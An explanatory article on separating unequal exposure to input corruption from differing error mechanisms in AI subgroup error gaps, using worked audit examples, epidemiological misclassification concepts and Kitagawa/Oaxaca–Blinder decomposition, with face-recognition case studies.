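# Separating unequal exposure from differing error mechanisms in AI subgroup error gaps

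## Two ways one group can end up with more errors

AI systems that recognise faces, transcribe speech or classify text often make more errors on some groups of people than on others. The difference between two groups' error rates on the same test is a subgroup error gap. Any such gap may arise because one group's inputs are damaged more often (blurred photographs, noisy recordings, mistranslated sentences) or because the same damage causes more errors for that group than for the other. Epidemiologists have long made similar distinctions in studies of disease, and these can be applied to AI systems with some care.

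Two invented audits show the difficulty. In each, auditors test a system on 1,000 photographs of people from group A and 1,000 of people from group B, then publish error rates of 9% for group A and 17% for group B.

In one audit, which we can call the exposure audit, the system errs on 5% of sharp photographs and 45% of blurred ones, regardless of which group the person belongs to. However, 10% of group A's photographs are blurred, compared with 30% of group B's. Group A has 45 errors on 900 sharp photographs and 45 on 100 blurred ones, for a total of 90. Group B has 35 errors on 700 sharp photographs and 135 on 300 blurred ones, for a total of 170.

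In the other, the susceptibility audit, 20% of the photographs in each group are blurred. Sharp photographs fail 5% of the time in both groups. Blurred photographs fail 25% of the time for group A and 65% of the time for group B. Group A therefore has 40 errors on sharp photographs and 50 on blurred ones, while group B has 40 and 130. The totals are again 90 and 170.

Readers cannot tell from the published figures alone which of these situations produced them. A larger sample would not help, because even a million photographs per group would only make the auditors more confident in the same 9% and 17%.

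### The three quantities behind a total

What the auditors left out is a record of which photographs were blurred. In general terms, a corruption is a recorded defect of an input that can cause an error, and three quantities describe how it affects a group:

- the corrupted share, *p*, is the fraction of the group's inputs that carry the corruption;
- the clean error, *a*, is the group's error rate on inputs without it;
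- the susceptibility, *d*, is the group's error rate on corrupted inputs minus its error rate on clean ones.

| Audit | Group | *p* | *a* | Error on corrupted inputs | *d* (percentage points) | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A | 10% | 5% | 45% | 40 | 9% |
| Exposure | B | 30% | 5% | 45% | 40 | 17% |
| Susceptibility | A | 20% | 5% | 25% | 20 | 9% |
| Susceptibility | B | 20% | 5% | 65% | 60 | 17% |

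A difference between groups in *p* is unequal exposure. A difference in *a* or *d* is mechanism heterogeneity, meaning that the system works less well for one group at the same level of corruption. This includes the clean error, *a*, because a gap can arise without corruption contributing to it. Suppose that 20% of each group's photographs are blurred and that blur adds 20 percentage points to the error rate in both groups, but the system fails on 5% of A's sharp photographs and 13% of B's. The total error rates are again 9% and 17%.

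The remedy differs between the two audits. In the exposure audit, it makes sense to spend money on capturing better photographs, with better cameras, better lighting, or a prompt to retake a bad picture. If B's share of blurred photographs falls to A's 10%, B's error rate falls to 9% and the gap closes. In the susceptibility audit, B's photographs are already as good as A's, so the model has to change, perhaps through further training on blurred photographs of group B or replacement by another model. If the error rate on B's blurred photographs then falls to 25%, the same as A's, that gap closes too.

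The wrong remedy would still narrow the gap, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Halving the blur for both groups in the susceptibility audit would bring the error rates to 7% and 11%, as would halving both groups' susceptibility in the exposure audit. In either case the gap would shrink from 8 points to 4, and the team could reasonably report progress even though the original inequality, in how blur affects people or in who gets blurred, would be unchanged.

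### Benchmarks, audits and evaluation by group

Figures like 9% and 17% usually come from a benchmark, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines, following earlier work, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The dataset supplies inputs and usually reference answers, and the metric turns the system's outputs into a number. Benchmarks are easy to rerun. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool, but its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

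The invented audits above are only benchmark runs, which are one part of an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set beforehand. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, adds that an audit does not end with the performance figures, because the audited organisation has to answer for what the auditors find. *Audit Cards* (2025) reserves the word "evaluation" for the underlying test that auditors run on the model, which here is the benchmark run.

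An overall score can hide a system's failure on one group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong is 90% accurate. Disaggregated evaluation can reveal such failures because it assesses and reports performance separately for each group. It exposed much higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers in five commercial speech recognisers. The Gender Shades study used it to find higher error rates for darker-skinned women in three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

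Evaluators usually split the test data by group and compute the same metrics on each part. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that the parts quickly get small once groups combine several attributes, such as race and sex. Separating clean from corrupted inputs makes them even smaller. In the exposure audit, only 100 of the 1,000 photographs of group A are blurred.

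Finding a gap this way does not explain it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) defines disparate performance as unequal results that come from sparse data, skewed datasets or modelling decisions. This definition places the cause in the training data or the model before anyone has looked at the inputs. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, note that evaluators commonly take a gap as evidence of unfairness, and argue that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups' data differ. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for gaps, from confirmatory ones, which have to account for everything else that affects performance. They think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory.

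Evaluators also can't avoid the problem by testing only on good inputs. In both invented audits, a test restricted to sharp photographs would show a 5% error rate for each group and so miss the gap. Barocas and colleagues describe a real case in which poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so an evaluation in good light conceals the disparity.

### Error rate, sensitivity and specificity

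The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of inputs. For a yes-or-no system, it combines two kinds of mistake, which often have different causes and harm different people.

The standard terms come from medical testing. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that doctors judge a new test against a "gold standard", the benchmark test for the disease. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the new test flags, and specificity is the proportion of people without it whom the test clears. The same definitions apply to algorithms. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* gives the false negative rate as one minus sensitivity and the false positive rate as one minus specificity. Which class counts as "positive" is a matter of convention.

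Suppose 200 of group B's 1,000 inputs are positives and 800 are negatives. If all 170 of the group's errors are misses, sensitivity is 15% and specificity is 100%. If all 170 are false alarms, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is about 79%. Few people would call these two systems equally good, even though both have a 17% error rate.

The spread can be just as wide in practice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) includes an algorithm that looks for an enlarged heart. Across the subgroups the study found, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. Some of the range in accuracy may reflect how common the condition was in each subgroup. The range in sensitivity is harder to explain this way, because how common a condition is does not by itself alter sensitivity.

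Groups can rank differently on sensitivity and specificity. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates software that British police use to search custody photographs for an unknown face. The software gives each candidate a similarity score and uses a threshold to decide which scores count as a match. With a strict threshold of 0.9, searches for people in the database returned the right person 98% of the time for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. With a looser threshold of 0.8, searches for people not in the database wrongly returned somebody 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Asian subjects did best on the measure corresponding to sensitivity, but white subjects did best on the one corresponding to specificity, with about a hundredth of the error rate for Asian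 subjects. The values of *p*, *a* and *d* therefore need to be worked out separately for each kind of error.

### Both patterns in face recognition

Face recognition is fairly similar to the invented audits, because its two kinds of error seem to have different sources. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's continuing tests, false negatives (failures to link two photographs of one person) depend strongly on image quality. They increase when dark-skinned people are under-exposed, when fair-skinned people are over-exposed, and when cameras aren't adjusted for very tall or short people. False positives (links between two different people) vary by group even when the images are good. NIST says one possible reason is that some groups are under-represented in the training images. Better photography should therefore help with a gap in false negatives, while a gap in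 false positives calls for work on the algorithm.

An earlier NIST test supports the part about photography. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. With police mugshots, taken in a set-up standardised to give good images across races, false negative rates were lowest for white and African American people and higher for Asian and American Indian people. With lower-quality photographs from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attributed the change to image quality. The comparison is a little rough because the mugshots were labelled with race and the border photographs only with country of birth.

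It also leaves open the question from the invented audits of whether travellers from Africa had badly lit photographs more often or the same bad light caused more errors for them. The answer depends partly on what the evaluators record as the corruption. If they record a dim room, and a dim room causes more errors on dark-skinned faces, the difference is in *d*. If they record an under-exposed face, the same dim room produces more under-exposed faces in one group, so the difference moves into *p* even though the events are identical. *p* and *d* therefore have no meaning until the evaluators specify exactly which defect they refer to.

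Smaller studies point to both causes. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) selected photographs to make face brightness more similar between white and African American women. The gap between the two groups' match scores shrank by up to 57.6%, which suggests that unequal inputs accounted for a good part of it. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested recognition on degraded synthetic faces. Gaps in false negatives between race and gender groups widened as degradation increased, as in the susceptibility audit, whereas gaps in false positives narrowed.

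The National Physical Laboratory tested the British police software on images of volunteers from every group in the same four set-ups, from custody-style portraits to selfies. Unequal exposure is therefore not an obvious explanation for the false positives, though it can't be ruled out, because lighting was uncontrolled in three of the set-ups. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the Home Office bought a new algorithm, which police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. Changing the model in this way is the remedy for a problem found by the susceptibility audit.

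In November 2026, police inspectors reported two problems with this kind of search. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian story, the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and some users were uploading blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Bad uploads lower accuracy for everyone. They would add to the gap through exposure only if they were more common for one group, and a count of blurred uploads by ethnicity would show whether they were. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that gaps also persist in the newest algorithms NIST has tested.

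### When the scoring is at fault

A third possibility is that the inputs are equally good and the system works equally well for both groups, but the benchmark marks right answers as wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks benchmarks for this, one task at a time. The auditor is instructed to report only faults in a task's definition, reference answer or scoring logic, and to leave out the tested system's mistakes.

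Faults like these produce a gap when they fall more heavily on one group. Suppose the system really errs on 90 of the 1,000 photographs in each group, and B's answer key is wrong for 80 photographs that the system got right. The auditors will count 170 errors for group B and publish error rates of 9% and 17%. The remedy is to correct the key, because new cameras would not affect those 80 miscounts and retraining the model to agree with the key would make the model worse.

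## What epidemiology means by differential misclassification and unequal exposure

An answer key that is wrong more often for one group is an example of what epidemiologists call differential misclassification. Differential exposure means that a group encounters a cause of disease more often, and differential vulnerability means that the cause harms that group more. Both terms describe what happened to people and why, whereas misclassification is an error in recording what happened.

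### Errors that depend on the group

In epidemiology, an exposure is anything that might affect health, such as smoking or asbestos, and an outcome is the disease or other result under study. Misclassification means putting someone in the wrong category for either one, such as recording a smoker as a non-smoker or a sick person as healthy. Misclassification of the outcome is nondifferential if sensitivity and specificity are the same for exposed and unexposed people, and differential if either one differs. Misclassification of the exposure is defined the same way, except that the comparison is between people with and without the outcome.

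The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has to judge such errors when it decides whether something causes cancer. *Information bias*, a chapter in IARC's 2024 handbook on bias, gives the example of firefighters, who probably have more medical screening than the general population, so doctors may find more of their prostate cancers even if firefighting does not cause any. Exposures can be misrecorded too. People with cancer may remember minor contact with pesticides that healthy people have forgotten. IARC points out that the healthy participants' forgetting is enough to create a false association, even if the patients' memories are perfectly accurate.

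The size of the distortion follows from a short formula:

observed risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 100 people in each group develop a disease, so the true risk is 10% in both. Specificity is 95% in both groups, so doctors wrongly diagnose 45 of the 900 healthy people in each. But sensitivity is 90% in group A and only 60% in group B. The researchers therefore count 90 + 45 = 135 cases in group A and 60 + 45 = 105 in group B. Group A's risk appears to be 29% higher (13.5% versus 10.5%), even though the true risks are equal.

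A larger study would not compensate for measurement error. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it would as one of five myths in epidemiology. Exposure errors can also be differential even if researchers record the exposure before anyone falls ill, and the paper lists the opposite belief as another myth. For example, people with a strong family history of a disease tend to report that history more accurately, and they are also more likely to develop the disease later. The accuracy of the record is then related to the outcome, even though nobody knew the outcome at the time.

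### Why equal error usually weakens an association

Now suppose that the groups really do differ, with a true risk of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and that sensitivity is 80% and specificity 95% in both. The observed risks are 20% (16% from true cases and 4% from false alarms) and 12.5% (8% and 4.5%). The difference falls from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and the ratio of the two risks falls from 2 to 1.6. Missed cases lower the figure more in the group with more disease, and false alarms raise it more in the group with less. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives the general result:

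observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier here is 0.75. Epidemiologists call this bias toward the null, the value that would indicate no effect. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), states that nondifferential misclassification of exposure biases the estimated effect toward the null "with some exceptions".

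The rule covers only comparisons, so a single figure can still be wrong. In the example, Group B's risk is 10%, but the researchers report 12.5%. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging studies of how common workplace hazards are, makes this point about prevalence estimates, which nondifferential errors can push up or down. Similarly, a benchmark with the same scoring fault for everyone could misstate both groups' error rates while showing a gap of roughly the right size.

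The exceptions are numerous enough to make the rule risky as a default:

- If specificity is perfect, equal sensitivity leaves the ratio of two risks intact. With 80% sensitivity, true risks of 20% and 10% become 16% and 8%.
- If sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 100%, the multiplier is negative and the association reverses.
- If the exposure has several levels, such as low, medium and high, the risk at the middle level may look too large. Some highly exposed people end up recorded there.
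- If the errors in exposure and outcome are related, as when the same people misreport both their exercise and their weight, the bias can go either way.
- If the errors affect a confounder (a third variable that researchers adjust for because it distorts the comparison), the adjustment is incomplete and the bias can again go either way.

Error rates must also be exactly equal to guarantee bias toward the null. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximate equality is not enough.

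Even where the rule holds, it describes an average over many studies. In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) simulated studies of 5,000 people each, with an exposure that doubles the risk of disease. They ran 500 studies for each of 25 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for the recorded exposure. At 95% sensitivity and perfect specificity, misclassification lowered the average estimated ratio only from 1.99 to 1.98, but it raised the estimate in 46% of individual studies. With both at 80%, the average fell to 1.28, and misclassification raised the estimate in none of the 500 studies. With both at 40%, the average was 0.93, so a harmful exposure looked slightly protective.

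This matters because people use the rule in arguments. For example, the recent article *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* responds to critics who think that urine tests of fluoride exaggerate its association with lower IQ. It replies that random errors in the tests would typically weaken the association, so the true one may be stronger than the published one. That reasoning is safer for a large body of research than for one study. It is also weaker if researchers select the statistically significant results, because significant estimates from noisy data tend to be too large, as van Smeden and colleagues note.

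Another exception applies to AI error gaps. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that any measurement error, even nondifferential error, can bias in either direction estimates of how an effect varies between groups. A difference in susceptibility, *d*, is such a variation. So even if an evaluator's record of blur is equally unreliable for both groups, the evaluator can't assume that the true difference in *d* is at least as large as the measured one.

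### How a threshold turns equal noise into unequal error

Flegal, Keyl and Nieto showed in 1991 that nondifferential errors can become differential when researchers cut a continuous quantity, measured with some random noise, into categories at a threshold. This can happen without any change in the measuring instrument.

In a hypothetical factory, researchers call a worker "highly exposed" if the true dust level at the worker's station is above 10 units. Their dust meter adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit to every reading, whether or not the worker later falls ill. More dust causes more illness, so workers who fall ill tend to come from dustier stations. In this simplified example, every highly exposed worker who fell ill was at 12 units and every highly exposed worker who stayed well was at 11. At 12 units, a reading falls below the threshold only if it is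 too low by more than 2 standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. At 11 units, it only has to be too low by more than 1 standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. Sensitivity is therefore 97.7% for the ill workers and 84.1% for the healthy ones.

Below the threshold, the pattern reverses. If the less exposed workers were at 9 units when they fell ill and 8 when they stayed well, specificity is 84.1% for the ill and 97.7% for the healthy. This can bias the result away from the null. Suppose 60% of ill workers and 30% of healthy ones were truly highly exposed. Measured with the meter, those shares would be 65% and 27%, widening the gap from 30 points to 38.

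More realistic distributions, with many people close to the threshold, can give the opposite result. In *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, Heavner and Burstyn (2015) simulated a million children and cut a noisy measure of chemical exposure at 61 different points. As in the factory, sensitivity was higher among children with the outcome (a high score on an autism observation scale) and specificity was higher among the others. But where risk rose steadily with exposure, the association looked weaker as noise increased. Heavner and Burstyn say the threshold effect occurs when the continuous exposure is measured with error and is related to the outcome, so that risk varies within each category. Most studies that find a real effect probably meet both conditions to some degree.

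The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that turn a score into a decision. Suppose face recognition software scores true matches between sharp photographs 2 units above the match threshold for group A and 1 unit above it for group B, so it misses none in either group. If blur adds the same random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, to everyone's scores, the software will miss 2.3% of group A's true matches and 15.9% of group B's.

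This counts as mechanism heterogeneity, even though blur disturbs both groups' scores equally. The difference comes from group B's lower scores on sharp photographs. Training that raised those scores could close the gap without making the model better at handling blur. Evaluators can check for the lower scores if they keep the raw scores, but not if they record only right and wrong answers.

Diagnostic tests are a fairly close precedent because they also convert a number into a category. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* reports a simulation that added the same kind of random error to continuous test results from infected and uninfected individuals. The proportion placed in the wrong result category appeared to differ between the two groups. The evidence is limited because the data showed only the net change in each category and the individuals'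 true infection status was unknown.

Recording corruption with a threshold can also mislead evaluators. Suppose the error rate is 5% on a perfectly sharp photograph and rises by 1 percentage point for each unit of blur, in both groups. The auditors label everything above 10 units "blurred". If group A's blurred photographs average 20 units and group B's average 40, the error rates on them will be 25% and 45%. Group B will seem twice as susceptible to blur, when its blurred photographs are just more blurred. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes a related statistical problem, in which cutting continuous variables into categories creates an apparent difference in effect. Recording the amount of blur, or at least several levels of it, would reduce the risk.

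### Differential exposure and differential vulnerability

Even when records are accurate, a poorer group may really have more disease, and researchers on health inequality then need to explain why. *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility* (Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead, 2018) describes two possible mechanisms, which can operate together. Differential exposure means that a cause of disease is more common in one social group, and differential effect means that the same cause does more harm in one group than in another.

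Alcohol shows why the distinction is useful. In many countries, disadvantaged groups have higher death rates from alcohol-related conditions, although heavy drinking is often more common among advantaged groups. If unequal exposure alone explained the gap, advantaged groups would have the higher death rates. Diderichsen and colleagues cite a Danish study that compared men who had more than 28 drinks a week with men who had at most 14. Heavy drinking was associated with 577 extra cases of alcohol-related disease per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) among well-educated men, and 866 among men with a short education.

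Many researchers call this second mechanism differential vulnerability. Diderichsen and colleagues prefer "differential susceptibility" because other fields use "vulnerability" to cover exposure to a hazard, susceptibility to it and the capacity to respond. Their term is clearer because it keeps the mechanism separate from exposure, and it also fits *d*.

They give an invented example about smoking and heart disease that has the same structure as the photograph audits. Heart disease affects 500 per 100,000 people in a rich group and 1,000 per 100,000 in a poor one, and smoking triples the risk in both. The other figures in this table follow from these numbers and the share of smokers in each group.

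| | Counterpart in an audit | Rich group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who smoke | *p* | 8% | 20% |
| Heart disease among non-smokers, per 100,000 | *a* | 431 | 714 |
| Extra heart disease among smokers, per 100,000 | *d* | 862 | 1,429 |
| Total, per 100,000 | error rate | 500 | 1,000 |

If the poor group smoked as rarely as the rich one, the gap of 500 would shrink by 171.4. If smoking instead added no more disease among the poor than among the rich, the gap would shrink by 113.3. Both changes together would remove 216.7. This is 68.0 less than the sum of the separate reductions, because that part of the gap exists only when both differences do, and either change alone would remove it. Any formula that divides a gap into parts has to account for this overlap. The remaining 283.3 is the gap among non-smokers, which no policy on smoking would reduce.

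The example also shows that susceptibility depends on the scale used to measure it. Smoking triples the risk in both groups, so comparing ratios shows no difference in susceptibility, but comparing extra cases shows that smoking does considerably more harm to the poor. *d* is a difference between two error rates, so it is like the comparison of extra cases. An audit that reported only the factor by which blur multiplies the error rate could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

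Diderichsen and colleagues conclude that if one group is more susceptible, prevention that cuts exposure equally for everyone benefits that group more. In the susceptibility audit, halving the blur likewise benefited group B more.

*Decomposing mental health inequities* (Herrera, Migali and Mateus, 2026) applies these ideas to 14 waves of a UK household survey, with about 292,000 observations from 50,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mental health of ethnic minority women was on average 1.83 points worse than that of other adults. The researchers split this gap using an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method that economists developed to study wage gaps. It separates the part of a gap explained by differences in recorded characteristics from the part left unexplained. Herrera and colleagues match the explained part to differential exposure, here to things like home ownership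 and neighbourhood cohesion, and the unexplained part to differential vulnerability, meaning that the same circumstances are associated with different mental health in the two groups.

Herrera and colleagues are rightly cautious about the second match. The unexplained part also contains everything the survey did not measure, and they say that nobody should read it as a clean estimate of differential vulnerability. The explained share ranged from 38% to 91% across their sensitivity analyses, which used different variables and ways of filling in missing answers. The unexplained part was not statistically significant in total, but it combined effects in opposite directions. Education was associated with less benefit for ethnic minority women than for others, and home ownership with more. These patterns reversed when the researchers used a questionnaire about psychological distress instead. They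 describe the decomposition as an accounting exercise and do not present it as a causal model.

An AI audit could have the same problem. If the auditors record blur but not poor lighting, and poor lighting is more common in group B's photographs, the extra errors it causes will fall into the unexplained part. They would look like a fault in how the model treats group B, although they come from unequal exposure to an unrecorded defect.

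### How the terms match AI evaluation

| Term in epidemiology | Counterpart in AI evaluation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A corruption, such as blur | Close, if evaluators define it precisely |
| Outcome | An error by the system | Close |
| Differential exposure | Unequal exposure: a difference in *p* | Close |
| Differential effect, or susceptibility | A difference in *d* | Close, when both are measured as differences |
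| Different risk among unexposed people | A difference in clean error, *a* | Close |
| Differential vulnerability | A difference in *d*, on the narrow meaning only | Loose, because many authors include exposure |
| Misclassification of exposure | A wrong record of whether an input is corrupted | Close |
| Misclassification of outcome | A right answer scored as wrong, or the reverse | Close |
| Differential misclassification | Wrong records or scores that are more common for one group | Close for records and scores, loose for the system's own errors |

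The last row is the most likely to cause confusion. In epidemiology, differential misclassification refers to faulty measurement of a variable that researchers want to compare. When evaluators study an AI classifier, its errors are the outcome, and the evaluators may have measured them perfectly. A gap in those errors is therefore not necessarily differential misclassification, even though the classifier does misclassify people.

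Suppose the diagnoses in the cohort example came from an AI system that reads scans, with a sensitivity of 90% for group A and 60% for group B. Researchers who want to know which group has more disease are using the system as a measuring instrument. For them, its errors are differential misclassification in the strict sense, and they make disease look 3 percentage points more common in group A. Evaluators who want to know how well the system works will count 10 missed cases and 45 false alarms in group A, and 40 and 45 in group B, giving error rates of 5.5% and 8.5%. That gap is also 3 points, but it is a real difference in the system's performance, and correcting for it as if it were measurement error would remove what the evaluators set out to study.

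Bias toward the null does not apply to the evaluators' question either. The evaluators are counting the system's mistakes, so even if those mistakes are mostly random, it does not follow that the real gap is larger than 3 points. Bias toward the null can come only from faults in the evaluation, such as a wrong answer key or a photograph wrongly recorded as sharp.

Calling a system's errors differential also does not explain them. In the exposure audit, the system's errors were differential overall but nondifferential once the auditors accounted for blur. In the susceptibility audit, they remained differential among the blurred photographs. Evaluators who borrow the term therefore need to state which recorded defects they held constant.

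## Dividing an error gap into parts

Evaluators who have recorded a corruption and measured *p*, *a* and *d* for each group can calculate how many points of the gap come from each of the three. The result depends on which group's rates they hold fixed and on whether they compare error rates by subtracting or by dividing. Identifying causes requires further assumptions.

### The formula and a worked example

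A group's clean inputs are a share 1 − *p* of the total and fail at the rate *a*. Its corrupted inputs are a share *p* and fail at the rate *a* + *d*. So:

error rate = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × (*a* + *d*) = *a* + *p* × *d*

In the last form, every input has the clean error rate, and corruption adds *p* × *d* on top.

To compare two groups, write B's *p* as A's *p* plus the difference between them, do the same for *d*, and multiply out. Subtracting A's error rate then leaves four terms, in which each difference is B's value minus A's:

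gap = (difference in *a*) + (A's *p* × difference in *d*) + (A's *d* × difference in *p*) + (difference in *p* × difference in *d*)

Suppose auditors test a system on 1,000 photographs from each group and record which ones are blurred.

| Group | *p* | *a* | *d* (points) | Errors on sharp photographs | Errors on blurred photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 20 | 36 of 900 | 24 of 100 | 6% |
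| B | 30% | 5% | 40 | 35 of 700 | 135 of 300 | 17% |

The gap is 11 points, and B is worse off on all three quantities. The formula divides the gap like this:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| Susceptibility | 10% × (40 − 20) | 2 |
| Exposure | 20 × (30% − 10%) | 4 |
| Interaction | (30% − 10%) × (40 − 20) | 4 |

The interaction part is easier to see if each group's extra errors from blur are drawn as the area of a rectangle with width *p* and height *d*. The area is 2 points for A and 12 for B. If A's rectangle sits in the bottom left corner of B's, the uncovered area consists of a strip above it (2 points, from susceptibility), a strip to its right (4 points, from exposure) and a corner piece (4 points, from the interaction), which exists only because B's rectangle is both wider and taller.

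In the exposure and susceptibility audits, the groups differed on only one quantity, so there was no corner and all 8 points of the gap fell into a single part. Groups in real audits will rarely differ on only one quantity.

### Why the savings from two remedies do not add up

The interaction part matters most when a team is choosing between remedies. If better cameras cut B's share of blurred photographs to A's 10%, B's error rate falls by 8 points, from 17% to 9%. If retraining instead cuts B's susceptibility to A's 20 points, B's error rate falls by 6 points, to 11%. Doing both lowers it by 10 points, to 7%, rather than by the sum of 14, because either remedy alone removes the 4 points of interaction and, like the overlap in the smoking example, they can be removed only once.

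The order of the work therefore affects how much credit each team gets. If the camera team goes first, it can report a reduction of 8 points, leaving 2 for the model team. If the model team goes first, it can report a reduction of 6, leaving 4 for the camera team. Both reports would be accurate, and in either case 1 point of the gap remains on sharp photographs.

Health researchers keep this joint part separate for similar reasons. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* uses data from a trial in Odisha, India, to distinguish unequal participation in a programme, unequal benefit from participating, and the joint contribution of the two.

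### Where the method comes from

This way of dividing a gap is much older than AI audits. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. One population may be older, or people of the same age may die at different rates. Her two-part version separates differences in composition from differences in rates, and her three-part version adds an interaction. The Oaxaca–Blinder method followed in 1973, in separate papers by the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom cited Kitagawa.

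Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two approaches give identical results only if the outcome is yes-or-no, all the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. An audit that records only whether each answer is right or wrong and whether each photograph is blurred or sharp meets these conditions, so the auditors can skip the regression unless they want to handle many input features at once. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only shares and rates, not individual records. Outsiders could therefore divide a company's error gap without seeing any photographs if the company published *p* and the two error rates for each group.

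The four-part version is also standard, though the names of the parts differ. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari (2021), in *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method*, derive it for health inequalities and call the exposure part the "endowments effect" and the susceptibility part the "coefficients effect". Their counterpart to the clean error part is a basic difference that includes the effects of everything the researchers did not measure. In an audit, the clean error part would likewise include the effects of poor lighting on sharp photographs if lighting was not recorded.

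The four-part formula also needs a sensible baseline. If the auditors had used blurred photographs as the baseline instead of sharp ones, the exposure and interaction parts would still be 4 points each, but the "clean error" part would become the gap on blurred photographs, which is 21 points, and the susceptibility part would become −18. For a corruption such as blur, the undamaged input is the obvious baseline. A feature such as indoor versus outdoor photography may not have an obvious baseline, in which case it is safer to report only the sum of the clean error and susceptibility parts, which is 3 points either way.

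### Choosing the reference group

Many published decompositions have only two parts, explained (here, exposure) and unexplained. Researchers assign the interaction to one of them by choosing a reference group, whose rates they hold fixed while substituting the other group's inputs.

With A as the reference group, the auditors multiply the difference in blur by A's susceptibility, so exposure accounts for 20% × 20 = 4 points, or 36% of the gap. With B as the reference group, they use B's susceptibility instead, and exposure accounts for 20% × 40 = 8 points, or 73%. Two auditors could therefore analyze the same photographs correctly and reach different conclusions, one that blur is a minor cause of the gap and the other that it is the main cause. Economists call this dependence on the reference group the index number problem.

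The first figure is how much A's error rate would rise if A's photographs were blurred as often as B's, and the second is how much B's error rate would fall if B's were blurred as rarely as A's. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2023) choose between them based on the planned intervention. Their formula hypothetically gives the disadvantaged group the advantaged group's level of exposure, so it uses the disadvantaged group's susceptibility. In the example, this attributes 8 points of the gap to exposure, 2 to susceptibility and 1 to clean error, with no separate interaction term. That is the right choice for a team considering better cameras for group B, because the cameras would change only B's exposure.

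Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, are less sure that this settles the matter. In their example of two hospitals with different death rates, they find neither direction more natural and are not sure that the two directions answer distinct policy questions. Their doubt is reasonable when an auditor wants to explain a gap and has no particular remedy in mind, because the auditor then has no good reason to prefer either 36% or 73%.

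### When the answer changes sign

In the blur example, exposure widens the gap with either reference group. Quintero and colleagues tested how often even this consistency in direction fails. They compared deaths in hospital among men and women, using records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The characteristics were age, type of intensive-care unit, and four measurements taken at admission, such as heart rate and temperature. They made 139 subsets that an analyst might plausibly study, including age bands, types of unit and random samples. They ran the decomposition on each subset with both reference groups and five kinds of statistical model, and counted the subsets in which the explained or unexplained part changed sign.

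| Model | Subsets with a reversal (of 139) | In the explained part | In the unexplained part | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 33 | 47 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer for tables) | 76 | 33 | 56 | 19 |

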